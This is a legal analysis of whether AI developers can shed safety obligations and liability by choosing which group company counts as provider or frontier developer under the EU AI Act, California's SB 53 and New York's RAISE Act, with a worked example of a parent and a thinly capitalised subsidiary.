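# Can AI developers shed safety obligations by restructuring who counts as the provider?

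## Providers, company groups and what it means to shed a duty

Laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) usually place duties on whoever fills a defined role, such as "provider" in the European Union or "frontier developer" in California, rather than on named companies. Large AI developers often consist of several companies under one owner, and the law treats each company as a separate person with its own contracts and debts. A developer therefore has some choice over which company fills the role and how much money that company holds. Whether it can use that choice to escape its safety obligations, or the fines and damages for breaching them, depends on the wording of the AI statutes, on company law, and on how regulators and courts treat corporate groups.

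### Why the duties attach to a role

A role-based obligation is a legal duty that falls on whoever fills a defined role. Legislators write laws this way because a statute must bind companies that don't exist yet, and because several companies may handle an AI product between the first training run and its final user. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, assigns different duties to providers, deployers (organisations that use an AI system under their own authority), importers, distributors and a few other roles. Providers have the heaviest duties. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, describes a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

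According to *Recital 79 Specification of the provider*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a specific person should take responsibility for launching a high-risk system (one for a sensitive use such as education), whether or not that person designed or developed it. This makes enforcement simpler, because a regulator investigating a faulty system can start from the name on the product and need not work out who wrote which part. But the company named on the product may not be the one that decides how it works.

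California's main regulated role is the frontier developer, which the state's 2025 statute defines as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10^26 computing operations (reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A group could thus have one company in the regulated role in Europe and another in California for the same model.

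*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes placing the duties on large companies as such, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. It points out that many dangers cannot be identified by examining any single model because they come from how a company works, including how it guards valuable algorithms against theft, vets staff who could sabotage its systems, and uses powerful models internally before release. This matters for company groups too, because only the party in control, meaning whoever can decide how a model is trained, released, changed and withdrawn, can do most of this work. If the law places the duty on an affiliate (a company under the same ownership or control) that has no access to the training computers and no authority over the engineers, the affiliate cannot perform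 it without help.

### Separate companies and limited liability

Two ideas from company law give developers their room for choice. Separate legal personality means that a company is a legal person distinct from its owners, with its own contracts, property and debts. Limited liability means that the owners can lose what they invested but need not pay the company's debts from their other wealth. Britain's highest court confirmed both in 1896, in the case of Aron Salomon, a boot maker who had turned his business into a company and held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares. When the company failed, its creditors could not make him pay. The same protection applies when the shareholder is a company, so a parent can own dozens of subsidiaries without being liable for their debts. Courts sometimes disregard the separation and make the owners pay, which lawyers call veil piercing, but they treat this as exceptional.

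Limited liability lets people invest in a business they do not run, because they know the most they can lose. Creditors who choose to deal with the business can protect themselves. For example, a bank that distrusts a small subsidiary can charge more interest or demand a guarantee from the parent. A person injured by the subsidiary's product had no such opportunity. This is why limited liability is more controversial for accidents than for loans, and why economists worry about judgment-proof companies, which could not pay the damages or fines they might face and so have less reason to take care.

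The AI statute binds whoever fills the role of provider. But company law lets a developer create a new company to fill that role, and then protects the developer from that company's debts.

In an invented example, a parent company with €40 billion in annual turnover trains and controls a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The parent also owns a "model company" with €20 million in turnover and €50 million in net assets (what it owns minus what it owes). The group names the model company as provider and puts that company's name on the product, but the parent's managers and engineers still make every decision about the model.

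The model company's €50 million would cover the claims of a few business customers. California's statute, however, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. If an incident caused €1 billion in losses, the company could pay only 5% of them, and less if it also owed money to other creditors. Such a company is thinly capitalised, meaning that it holds far less money than it would need to pay for the harm its activity could cause.

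### What there is to shed

"Shedding an obligation" can mean three things, and an arrangement that achieves one of them may fail at another.

The duty to act safely is a duty to test the model, document it, secure it and report incidents. A parent sheds this duty if the law no longer requires the parent to do any of that work. In the running example, the work might still get done, because the parent's engineers could do it under a contract with the model company. The public would then lose little, as long as the engineers did it well. If the parent refused to help, the model company would soon be in breach of its duty. A regulator with the power to order the model off the market could respond effectively, because the parent would lose its sales however little money the provider had.

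Fines for breaching an AI duty often rise with turnover, so the regulator must settle whose turnover to count and who has to pay. One percent of turnover is €400 million for the parent and €200,000 for the model company. If the regulator may count only the model company's turnover, a percentage fine has almost no force. If it may count the whole group's turnover but collect only from the model company, a one percent fine is eight times that company's net assets, and most of it will go unpaid. For the group to bear the fine, the law has to let the regulator both count the parent's turnover and collect from the parent.

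Compensation goes to the people harmed, and its size depends on the harm, not on any company's turnover. Victims can collect only what the assets and insurance of the companies they successfully sue will cover. A rule that makes the parent pay the regulator's fine does not by itself give victims a claim against the parent, so they may still have only the model company's €50 million to collect from. Conversely, a court might hold the parent liable to victims for its own carelessness in training the model, while a regulator whose powers stop at the named provider could fine only the model company.

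### Four ways to move the role

*Naming a subsidiary.* In the running example, which is the simplest arrangement, the parent keeps control and lets a company it owns appear as provider. It is disputed whether the EU definition permits this. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, argues that the words "has developed" stop companies from avoiding responsibility by outsourcing, because responsibility goes to the company that puts its name on the product, whoever did the technical work. That argument is persuasive when a company hires outside programmers and sells the result under its own brand, but much less so when a powerful company does the technical work and its small subsidiary owns the brand. The subsidiary can then say that it "had the model developed" by its parent, and so would seem to fit the definition of provider.

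*Passing the role downstream.* A downstream company builds on, modifies or sells a model that another company developed. It may share no owner with the developer, and it may be much poorer. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but must generally still hand over information and give technical help. An importer that only brings a foreign company's system into the EU has its own, lighter duties, but becomes the provider if it also takes any of those steps.

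This rule has a sensible purpose, since a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for grading exams knows things about that use which the chatbot's maker does not. But it also gives both sides a reason to avoid the provider role, a problem that *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) discusses as finger-pointing. A provider can describe its system's intended purpose so narrowly that an ordinary customer changes that purpose almost as soon as it starts using the system, and the role moves to the customer. Customers, in turn, may prefer to steer a system with written instructions instead of retraining it, so as to stay below the line of "substantial modification". The paper cites an older dispute under EU data-protection law, in which Microsoft argued that a school, and not Microsoft, had to tell students what was happening to their data. That dispute concerned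 information and not physical safety, but it shows a large supplier claiming that a much weaker customer held the legal role.

For general-purpose models, the transfer may be less complete than it looks. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats such a model as a building block that becomes part of an AI system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. One company can therefore be the provider of the finished system while another remains the provider of the model inside it. Even a transfer made in good faith may reduce safety. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sees advantages in placing duties directly on downstream companies, but warns that if many more of them have to produce safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, the quality of those cases may fall. There may be too few experts to write them,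 and regulators may have too little time to read each one closely.

*Splitting the work among affiliates.* A group can have one company train the model, a second own the weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and a third sell access to customers. No single company then does everything that legislators had in mind when they defined the provider. The company responsible for securing the weights may not be the one that stores them. Splitting can also keep each company below the threshold that triggers regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that, under their own proposal, a developer might spread its research spending over several companies so that none of them reaches the threshold.

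They reply that other fields of law have faced the same tactic and developed responses to it. Besides veil piercing, they cite bankruptcy courts that pool the assets and debts of related companies, a labour-law test that treats several companies as one enterprise, and banking rules that look for common control. They add that evasion would be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier, perhaps five to ten in the United States. The second argument is weaker than the first. A regulator may see what a group has done and still lack the power to undo it, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the statute provides the legal tools and how readily courts use them. California's legislature included one such tool in its law, which counts affiliates' combined revenue when defining a large developer.

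*Selling to a weak buyer.* The developer can also sell the model, and the duties that go with it, to a company that has little money. If the buyer really does take over the decisions, the party in control now has the duty to act safely but lacks the money to pay fines and compensation. If the seller instead keeps an exclusive licence to use the model, runs it on its own computers and holds an option to buy it back, the position is close to the running example, except that the seller owns no shares in the buyer. A rule based only on share ownership would miss the connection. After either kind of sale, victims can still argue that the seller trained the model carelessly. In California, the role belongs to whoever trained the model, so it stays with the seller.

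### Ordinary reasons for the same structures

Company groups arrange themselves in these ways for reasons that have nothing to do with AI safety law. A group may keep its intellectual property in one country for tax purposes, or open a local company because customers and employees there expect one. It may put a new business into its own subsidiary so that outside investors can buy a share of that business only. The AI Act also gives foreign developers a reason to have a presence in the EU, since providers based elsewhere need an authorised representative there. A local subsidiary can do that job while the foreign parent remains the provider. An organisation chart alone therefore doesn't prove intent to evade. This also weakens the claim that evasion would be obvious, because a tax adviser or a lawyer worried about damages could draw up the same chart.

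When Yew and colleagues wrote in mid-2025, they found little documentation of companies working around the AI Act and relied largely on parallels from other fields, such as a Chrysler car whose design let it count as a "light truck" under American environmental rules. They also collected estimates of compliance costs, which suggest that bringing some AI systems into line with the Act might cost as much as €400,000. For the parent in the example, that is a thousandth of one percent of annual turnover and hardly worth a reorganisation, although the duties on a frontier model may well cost more. The Act's heaviest fines reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover, which for the same parent would be €2.8 billion, and compensation for a large accident could cost more still. A developer that restructured with the law in mind would therefore have far more to gain by shedding the fines and compensation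 than by shedding the safety work.

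## The EU AI Act's text: who can become the provider

A group that wants to choose who counts as its provider must fit its arrangement to the definition in Article 3(3) of the AI Act, on which most of the Act's heavier duties depend. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the new text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the EU did not change this definition when it amended the Act in July 2026.

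### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition opens with "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". A single company is a legal person, but a corporate group is not, and the 68 definitions that the European Commission lists for the original Act include none for a group, an affiliate or an undertaking (in EU competition law, an economic unit that may consist of several companies). The definition also doesn't require a provider to have any money, staff or technical knowledge, so the small model company in the running example can become the provider despite its lack of money.

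The model company must then either develop the model or have it developed. In ordinary English, having something developed means deciding that you want it and asking someone else to make it, as when a homeowner has a kitchen built. In the running example, the parent, not the model company, decided to train the model, chose the data and paid for the computers. The model company may not have existed when training began. A company that merely receives a finished model from its parent has not had it developed in this sense.

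Lawyers can close the gap with a contract, signed before training starts, in which the subsidiary orders a model and the parent agrees to train it for a fee. This makes the subsidiary the customer on paper. Because the parent appoints the subsidiary's directors, the subsidiary could never have refused or changed the order, but the definition does not require the customer to have had a real choice.

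The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an example similar to a parent training a model that its subsidiary releases. If company A has a model developed "on its behalf" by company B, and A places it on the market, A is the provider. The phrase "on its behalf", which is not in the statute, helps a regulator slightly, because a parent that trains a model for its own commercial ends is hardly working for its subsidiary. But the example does not mention companies under common ownership, and the Commission adds that each case needs its own assessment. The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

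The definition also requires the provider to place the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The Act counts any supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity as making available, even if it is free. The parent is most exposed on this requirement because it clearly develops the model, so it becomes the provider if it is also the first to supply it in the EU. According to the European Commission, an upstream company that develops a model and first makes it available to a downstream company on the EU market is the model's provider, even when the downstream company builds it into its own product. If handing the model to the subsidiary counts as such a supply, the parent becomes the provider before the subsidiary sells anything.

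The text does not settle whether a transfer within a group counts as a supply to the market. A regulator could argue that the two companies are separate legal persons with a contract between them, and that a group which relies on this separation to limit its debts can hardly deny it when the model is transferred. The group would answer that the parent was only a contractor delivering what its customer had ordered, like company B in the Commission's example. If every such delivery were a supply to the market, every outside programming firm would become a provider and the words "has developed" would have little use. The answer therefore depends on whether the parent is the model's supplier or the subsidiary's contractor, and who made which decisions would matter much more than the contract's title.

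Finally, the provider must market the model "under its own name or trademark". If the subsidiary licenses the parent's famous brand for the model, it is arguably trading under somebody else's trademark. The group could transfer the brand to the subsidiary, but the company facing the fines and claims would then own a valuable asset that creditors could reach. It could also launch the model under an unknown name, but would lose some sales. Many groups would instead give the subsidiary a company name that includes the parent's, though regulators could then argue about whose name customers saw. None of the Commission's examples of providers depends on branding, so they offer little guidance on this point.

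A carefully prepared model company, with an early contract and its own brand, therefore probably qualifies as a provider, but its parent may qualify too. The definition does not limit a model to one provider, although the Act's preamble refers to a specific person and the guidelines refer to "the provider". A court that gave most weight to the Act's purpose could plausibly hold that the parent develops the model and places it on the market through a company it controls, while one that kept to the wording could plausibly find that only the subsidiary is a provider.

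### A foreign parent and its EU office

Moving the parent abroad does not free it from the Act, which covers providers wherever they are based if they place models or systems on the EU market. A foreign provider must give an authorised representative in the EU a written mandate before releasing a general-purpose model there, under the rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Article 22* contains a matching rule for high-risk systems.

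A representative carries out the provider's obligations within the limits of its mandate. Authorities may write to the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it, according to Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act. But the provider keeps its role. A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaking the rules must end the mandate and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This safeguard may work when the representative is an independent law firm, but a subsidiary would have to report its own parent, whose managers can replace the subsidiary's directors at short notice.

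A foreign parent thus remains bound by every duty if its Dublin or Paris office is the authorised representative, but it may have no role at all if the same office is named as the provider. An office named as the provider needs no representative because it is already in the EU.

### Rebranding, modifying and repurposing a high-risk system

Article 25 covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool, and explicitly allows the provider role to pass to another party. This happens when that party puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it or changes its purpose. In each case, the parties have considerable room to decide in advance who will be the provider.

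A distributor, importer, deployer or "other third-party" that puts its name on a high-risk system becomes the provider, but the parties' contract may allocate the obligations differently. The European Commission's current text of the article does not specify how far such a contract can go. The contract might only settle which of the two companies does the paperwork and bears the cost, so that a regulator could still pursue the company whose name is on the product. Or it might change who owes the duty to the public. The wording does not limit the choice to companies that are able to perform the obligations.

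Before a high-risk system is sold, a conformity assessment checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. The original provider writes the assessment. Expected updates and customer adjustments listed there do not transfer the provider role, but a customer who makes the same adjustments may become the provider if the assessment leaves them out.

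The third trigger depends on the system's intended purpose, which the original provider also largely defines. The Act bases it on the provider's instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales material. Suppose the parent in the running example sells an office assistant for "general drafting and analysis" and excludes recruitment in its terms. A recruitment agency with twelve employees uses it to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The agency becomes the provider and must test, document and monitor a system whose inner workings it cannot see. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for unintended uses that a provider should expect. But the trigger refers only to the intended purpose, so the agency would become the provider even if the parent could have predicted what it did.

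Sales material is the main limit on this tactic. If the parent's salespeople show recruiters how well the assistant ranks applicants, recruitment is part of the intended purpose even if the terms exclude it, and the parent was the provider of a high-risk system from the start. A narrow purpose protects a developer only if the developer stops marketing the wider uses. The developer of a general chatbot may lose little by doing so, since customers discover those uses without help.

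Once the role has moved, the original provider must cooperate closely with the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes providing documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and targeted technical access for testing. The amendments also added fines for failing to cooperate. The duty does not apply, however, if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". One sentence in the terms of use can therefore make a customer, such as the recruitment agency, the provider and also deny it the help it would need.

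This exception is oddly drafted because it disapplies the whole paragraph, including the rule that the first provider stops being the provider of that system. On a literal reading, a developer that uses the exception would keep a provider role it might otherwise have lost. The rest of the sentence mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents, so a court would more likely treat the exception as a release from those duties. Even the literal reading would help the recruitment agency little, because before the change the developer was the provider of an ordinary system and owed few of the high-risk duties.

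Under a neighbouring paragraph, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system or model used in it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of supplies. The paragraph exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models, but not suppliers who forbid high-risk uses. A developer whose terms forbid use in recruitment may therefore still have to sign an agreement with a recruiter that has become the provider. The developer will probably argue that a customer who broke the terms of use cannot demand an agreement, and the text does not settle this.

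Article 25 is more useful than the definition of provider to a corporate group that wants to shed obligations, because it expressly releases the first provider. A parent could place a recruitment system on the market under its own name and then let a subsidiary rebrand it. The subsidiary is a separate legal person and may well count as a distributor or "other third-party". On the wording alone, the subsidiary becomes the provider, and the parent only has to cooperate with a company it already controls. EU courts refuse to let people rely on EU rules for abusive ends, and a rebranding with no commercial purpose would risk such a refusal. The outcome is harder to predict if there is a plausible sales reason for the rebranding.

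None of this applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre, the AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and supply-chain responsibilities. Those guidelines could narrow some of these loopholes before any company can use them.

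### Modifying a general-purpose model

The obligations for general-purpose models already apply, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its answers to common questions. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider, but the Commission's guidelines do. Under the guidelines, the provider role is much harder to shift to another company than under Article 25.

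Under the EU AI Act, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training on huge amounts of data. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards, or that others do on the provider's behalf, belongs to the same model, whether before or after release. A group therefore cannot have one affiliate train a model and another refine it on the first affiliate's instructions, and then present the result as a new model with a new provider.

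A company that is separate from a model's provider and acts on its own behalf can become the provider of a modified version only if it significantly changes the model's capabilities, generality, or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities behind such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's rough test for a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

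If the developer has not disclosed the original model's training compute and the modifier cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other model. The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations.

| What the modifier knows | The modifier becomes provider above |
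|---|---|
| The original took 10^26 operations | 3.3 × 10^25 operations |
| Original figure unknown; model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 operations |
| Original figure unknown; model has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 operations |

To become the provider of a model trained with 10^26 operations, a modifier must use more than three times the computing at which the Act presumes the most advanced capabilities and applies its strictest rules, which a poor company cannot afford. If the developer keeps its training figure secret and the modifier cannot estimate it, the threshold falls tenfold, so secrecy makes it somewhat easier to pass the role on. Even then, the modifier needs a third of the computing that brings a model under the strictest rules, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

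The parent in the running example could lend its model company the computers, but then it would be hard to argue that the model company acted for itself. The guidelines come closest to addressing who controls the model in a footnote, where the Commission suggests that control over the model's weights may be an important factor in deciding who made a modification. Its example is a customer who trains a model further through an API, a connection to software on the developer's servers. If the weights never leave the parent's servers and the parent's engineers run the job, the modification looks like the parent's own.

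A modifier that crosses the threshold becomes the provider of the modified version, but the original developer remains responsible for the original because the guidelines, unlike Article 25, do not release the first provider. The modifier's duties on documentation, copyright and training data cover only what it changed, while its systemic-risk duties apply in full because the Commission believes that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do. A corporate group could try to exploit these rules by withdrawing the original and selling only the modified version, but it would have to pay for the extra training and show that its subsidiary had acted independently.

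### Excluding the EU market

A developer can avoid being the provider much more easily when it supplies its model outside the EU. Suppose a US developer gives a model to an American company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU. The Commission treats the model as having reached the EU market with the app, and the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside products meant for the EU, the company that sells the app becomes the provider of the model as well.

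An app maker can become the provider through a clause in somebody else's licence, without doing any computing, whereas a modifier of a model trained with 10^26 operations must use more than 3.3 × 10^25 operations to take on the role. The app maker's duties are also broader, because the guidelines limit some of a modifier's duties to the modification but include no such limit for the app maker. It would have to describe training it never saw, and test and secure a model that it may reach only through another company's servers.

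The rule is reasonable for a developer that really stays out of Europe. It would be unfair to hold a small American laboratory responsible in the EU because a customer ignored the licence. The rule also gives customers a strong reason to respect the exclusion, since they would otherwise take on obligations they could not meet. It becomes a problem when the customer belongs to the developer's own corporate group.

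If the parent permits its affiliate to sell in the EU, it has not excluded the EU. If the licence forbids the sale but the parent's managers approve the affiliate's European sales plan, the prohibition is clear on paper, but the group's conduct contradicts it, so the exclusion is arguably not "unequivocal". A parent that objected to the sales could stop them by instructing the affiliate's directors. If the parent's computer records also showed that it was answering requests from European users every day, and it continued to do so, it could hardly claim to have excluded use in the EU.

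A lawyer could argue that only the licence counts, but this is the weaker reading. It relies on the fact that the guidelines refer to what "the upstream actor" has excluded, without mentioning its affiliates. The Commission's stated aim, however, is to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the EU complies with the Act, and a licence clause that nobody in the group intends to respect works against that aim.

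If the buyer is instead an unrelated company with little money, the exclusion could be sincere, or at least impossible to disprove. The buyer would then become the provider, even though it could neither do the required work nor pay the fines.

Yew and colleagues anticipated both kinds of tactic in their study of "avoision", conduct that respects the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They sort how companies might respond to the AI Act into three tiers. Some might stay outside the Act's scope, for example by distancing a model from the EU market. Others might claim an exemption, such as the one for scientific research. The rest might accept that the Act applies but place themselves in a category with lighter obligations. Shifting the provider role to another company belongs in this third tier. The study gives historical parallels for each tier. For example, when the EU began to regulate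 genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to obtain similar plants that the rules did not cover.

Yew and colleagues list only tactics that are lawful on the wording, contrary to the law's intent and economically worthwhile. A narrow intended purpose probably meets all three criteria. An EU exclusion that the developer's own affiliate ignores may fail the first, which would make it a plain breach. Yew and colleagues present the tactics as hypotheses, so the list does not show how often companies use them.

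### Splitting the work or selling the model

A group that splits the work among affiliates can still name a provider, because the definition does not require one company to do everything. The affiliate that sells access can "have" the model developed by the others, and the group may present this seller, probably the poorest affiliate, as the provider. The group faces the same obstacles as with the model company, because a regulator can ask whether the seller really ordered the model and whether the company that trained it had already supplied it to the market.

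A regulator could also use the Commission's rule for joint projects to argue that a parent company is the provider of a model its subsidiaries develop. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium and the consortium places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. In a corporate group, the obvious coordinator is the parent, which sets the budget and the release date. The Commission wrote the rule for collaborations, and a group would object that a parent with subsidiaries is not a consortium. Still, the rule shows that the Commission is willing to treat the organisation that directs the work as the provider, even when others share in the development.

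Splitting training between affiliates does little to avoid the computing thresholds. Later work by or for the provider counts as part of the same model, so two affiliates cannot each claim half of the training and stay below 10^25 operations. If a developer uploads its model to a repository that somebody else hosts, the European Commission still regards the developer as the provider.

The law also defines fewer roles for models than for systems, because its definitions of importer, distributor and deployer mention only AI systems. A company that only resells a foreign recruitment tool can be an importer or distributor, with lighter obligations than a provider, but those roles don't cover a company that resells a model on its own. If that company neither developed the model nor had it developed, it does not fit the definition of provider either, so the regulator must trace the model back to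 its developer. This makes it harder for a group to argue that no company upstream is the provider.

Selling a model as an asset to a weak buyer is a rather unreliable way to shed the provider role, because a model is placed on the market when it is "first" supplied in the EU. If the seller has already released the model there, the seller remains the company that placed it on the market, even if the buyer later sells it. If the sale comes before any release and the buyer is in the EU, the sale may itself be the first supply, which again makes the seller the provider. The words "has developed" also fit the buyer poorly, because it did not commission the model.

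Selling the shares of the provider company is simpler. The company remains the same legal person with the same name, contracts and duties, and only its owner changes. The AI Act requires no step for this. A parent that had set up a company as the provider of its model could sell that company to a buyer with little money and keep the engineers, the computers and an exclusive licence. The company would still meet the definition of provider after the sale, although the parent would control the model without owning any part of the company.

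### Group language in Article 75

The Digital Omnibus shows that the EU's legislators had corporate groups in mind in 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Omnibus took effect three days after its publication on 24 July. It includes a new version of Article 75, which sets out when the AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model.

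The AI Office previously had authority over an AI system only if the same provider developed both the system and its underlying model. A group could have kept its chatbot outside that authority by having one company develop the model and another develop the chatbot. The European Commission's *Article 75* now also covers systems and models from "providers forming part of the same undertaking", with exceptions including AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. The AI Office also supervises deployers that belong to the provider's undertaking. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Office's online complaints form already applies the new wording.

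The choice of phrase matters because "same undertaking" treats the companies as parts of one economic unit, as competition law does. EU data-protection law uses "group of undertakings" to mean a controlling undertaking and those it controls, which treats them as separate businesses linked by control. In June, the European Parliament (2026) replaced its own March amendments with the text it had agreed with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the final law uses "same undertaking". The Omnibus added definitions of small and medium-sized companies to the Act but did not define "undertaking".

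The new wording helps a parent company that wants to escape the provider role. "Providers forming part of the same undertaking" implies that one group can contain several providers, each a separate company. If the legislators had thought the whole group was already the provider, they would not have needed the phrase. They also amended one definition and inserted two more without adding group language to the definition of provider, so a court may conclude that they left it out deliberately.

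The inference has limits, because Article 75 settles which authority is in charge. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council say the change is meant to ensure coherence and effectiveness. They do not discuss who should bear the duties, and may not have considered that question. Elsewhere in the same regulation, they refused to let group structure reduce a duty. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified quality management system for high-risk AI, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. With €20 million in turnover, the model company might look like a medium-sized business on its own accounts, but its link to the parent would disqualify it. A regulator could cite this rule as evidence that the Act does not let a large group use a small subsidiary to avoid its duties. The group would respond that the rule shows the legislators wrote such restrictions expressly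 when they wanted them.

The amendment makes a split group easier to supervise, because one office can examine the model and the product together. But the AI Office's powers still depend on a company's role. When it investigates a system under Article 75, it may enter the premises "of the operator concerned", and an operator is a company in one of the Act's listed roles, such as provider, deployer or importer. If the parent has none of these roles, the power to inspect does not obviously extend to the building where its engineers train the model.

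## American AI statutes: training, revenue and affiliates

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, makes whoever trained a model responsible for its safety, regardless of whose name is on the product. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or other material changes the developer later makes.

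A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person that, directly or through intermediaries, controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. The definition does not mention shares, so control through a contract may be enough.

### Which company owes the duties

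The parent in the running example trained the model and has €40 billion in turnover, so it is a large frontier developer under SB 53. The model company has no duties under the statute because it has trained nothing and only sells the model under its own name. Even if the group had made the model company its EU provider, the parent would still have to comply in California.

Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. But most of the law's obligations apply only to large developers, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins. These developers must also have a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report and give safety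 staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 may leave a gap when a parent company trains a model and its affiliate releases it. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, which means making it available to a "third party", a term the statute does not define. If the affiliate is a third party, the parent deploys the model by handing it over for sale and must publish the report by then. If the affiliate is not a third party, only the affiliate makes the model available to third parties, and it is not a frontier developer, so nobody owes the report.

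A court would have good reason to reject that reading. The legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and a parent that runs the model on its own servers is making it available to customers, even if another company bills them. If a court did accept the reading, the developer would avoid only the transparency report, because the framework, the incident reports and the summaries on internal use do not depend on deployment.

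To transfer the whole role, the group would have to transfer the training to the model company. The model company could rent the parent's computers, hire the parent's engineers under a contract and formally start the training run. But a frontier developer must also be a person that "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and SB 53 does not specify whether the user is the company that pays for the computers, owns them or directs the work. A parent that designed the run and ordered it to begin could well count as having initiated the training and used the computing power. The definition also allows more than one company to be the frontier developer of the same model.

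If a court nevertheless accepted the paperwork, the model company would be a large frontier developer despite its €20 million in turnover, because the parent's revenue counts too. The parent would have no duties, because the affiliate rule affects how heavy the model company's duties are but does not make the parent responsible for them.

This would weaken the law. The model company would have to write the safety framework, but the people able to follow it would work for the parent. If the parent used the model in its own research, the group could argue that this was not the model company's "internal use", so the state might receive no summary of the risks. The parent's engineers could also lose the special whistleblower protection for a frontier developer's safety employees, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on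 Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists removing contractors from the special protection among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

### Splitting the training or selling the model

Suppose one affiliate trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another refines it with 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model under SB 53. But a frontier developer must itself have used enough computing power to cross the threshold, and neither affiliate has. SB 53 adds together affiliates' revenue but not their computing power. Read literally, it covers the model but regulates neither affiliate as its frontier developer.

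The wording is sensible in other cases, because without it a start-up that slightly modified somebody else's frontier model might become a frontier developer through a training run it took no part in. To cover the two affiliates, California's Attorney General could argue either that the rule for counting operations adds the original run to the second affiliate's total, or that a parent which directed both companies used all the computing power itself. The second argument is safer because it would not also cover the start-up.

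A company that sells its model remains a frontier developer, but its duties for that model are less certain. SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", and a seller can argue that the model is no longer its own. The buyer has no duty to report because it has not trained a model.

The group could instead sell its shares in the subsidiary that trained the model. The subsidiary would remain a frontier developer, but it might stop being a large one within a year or two if the buyer had little revenue. The timing is unclear because the law does not specify whether the previous year's revenue includes a former affiliate's. If the old parent kept an exclusive licence, ran the model and held an option to buy the subsidiary back, the Attorney General could argue that the parent still controlled the subsidiary and was therefore still an affiliate.

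### New York's version

New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of frontier developer, large frontier developer and affiliate almost word for word, so the parent in the running example is again the regulated company. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

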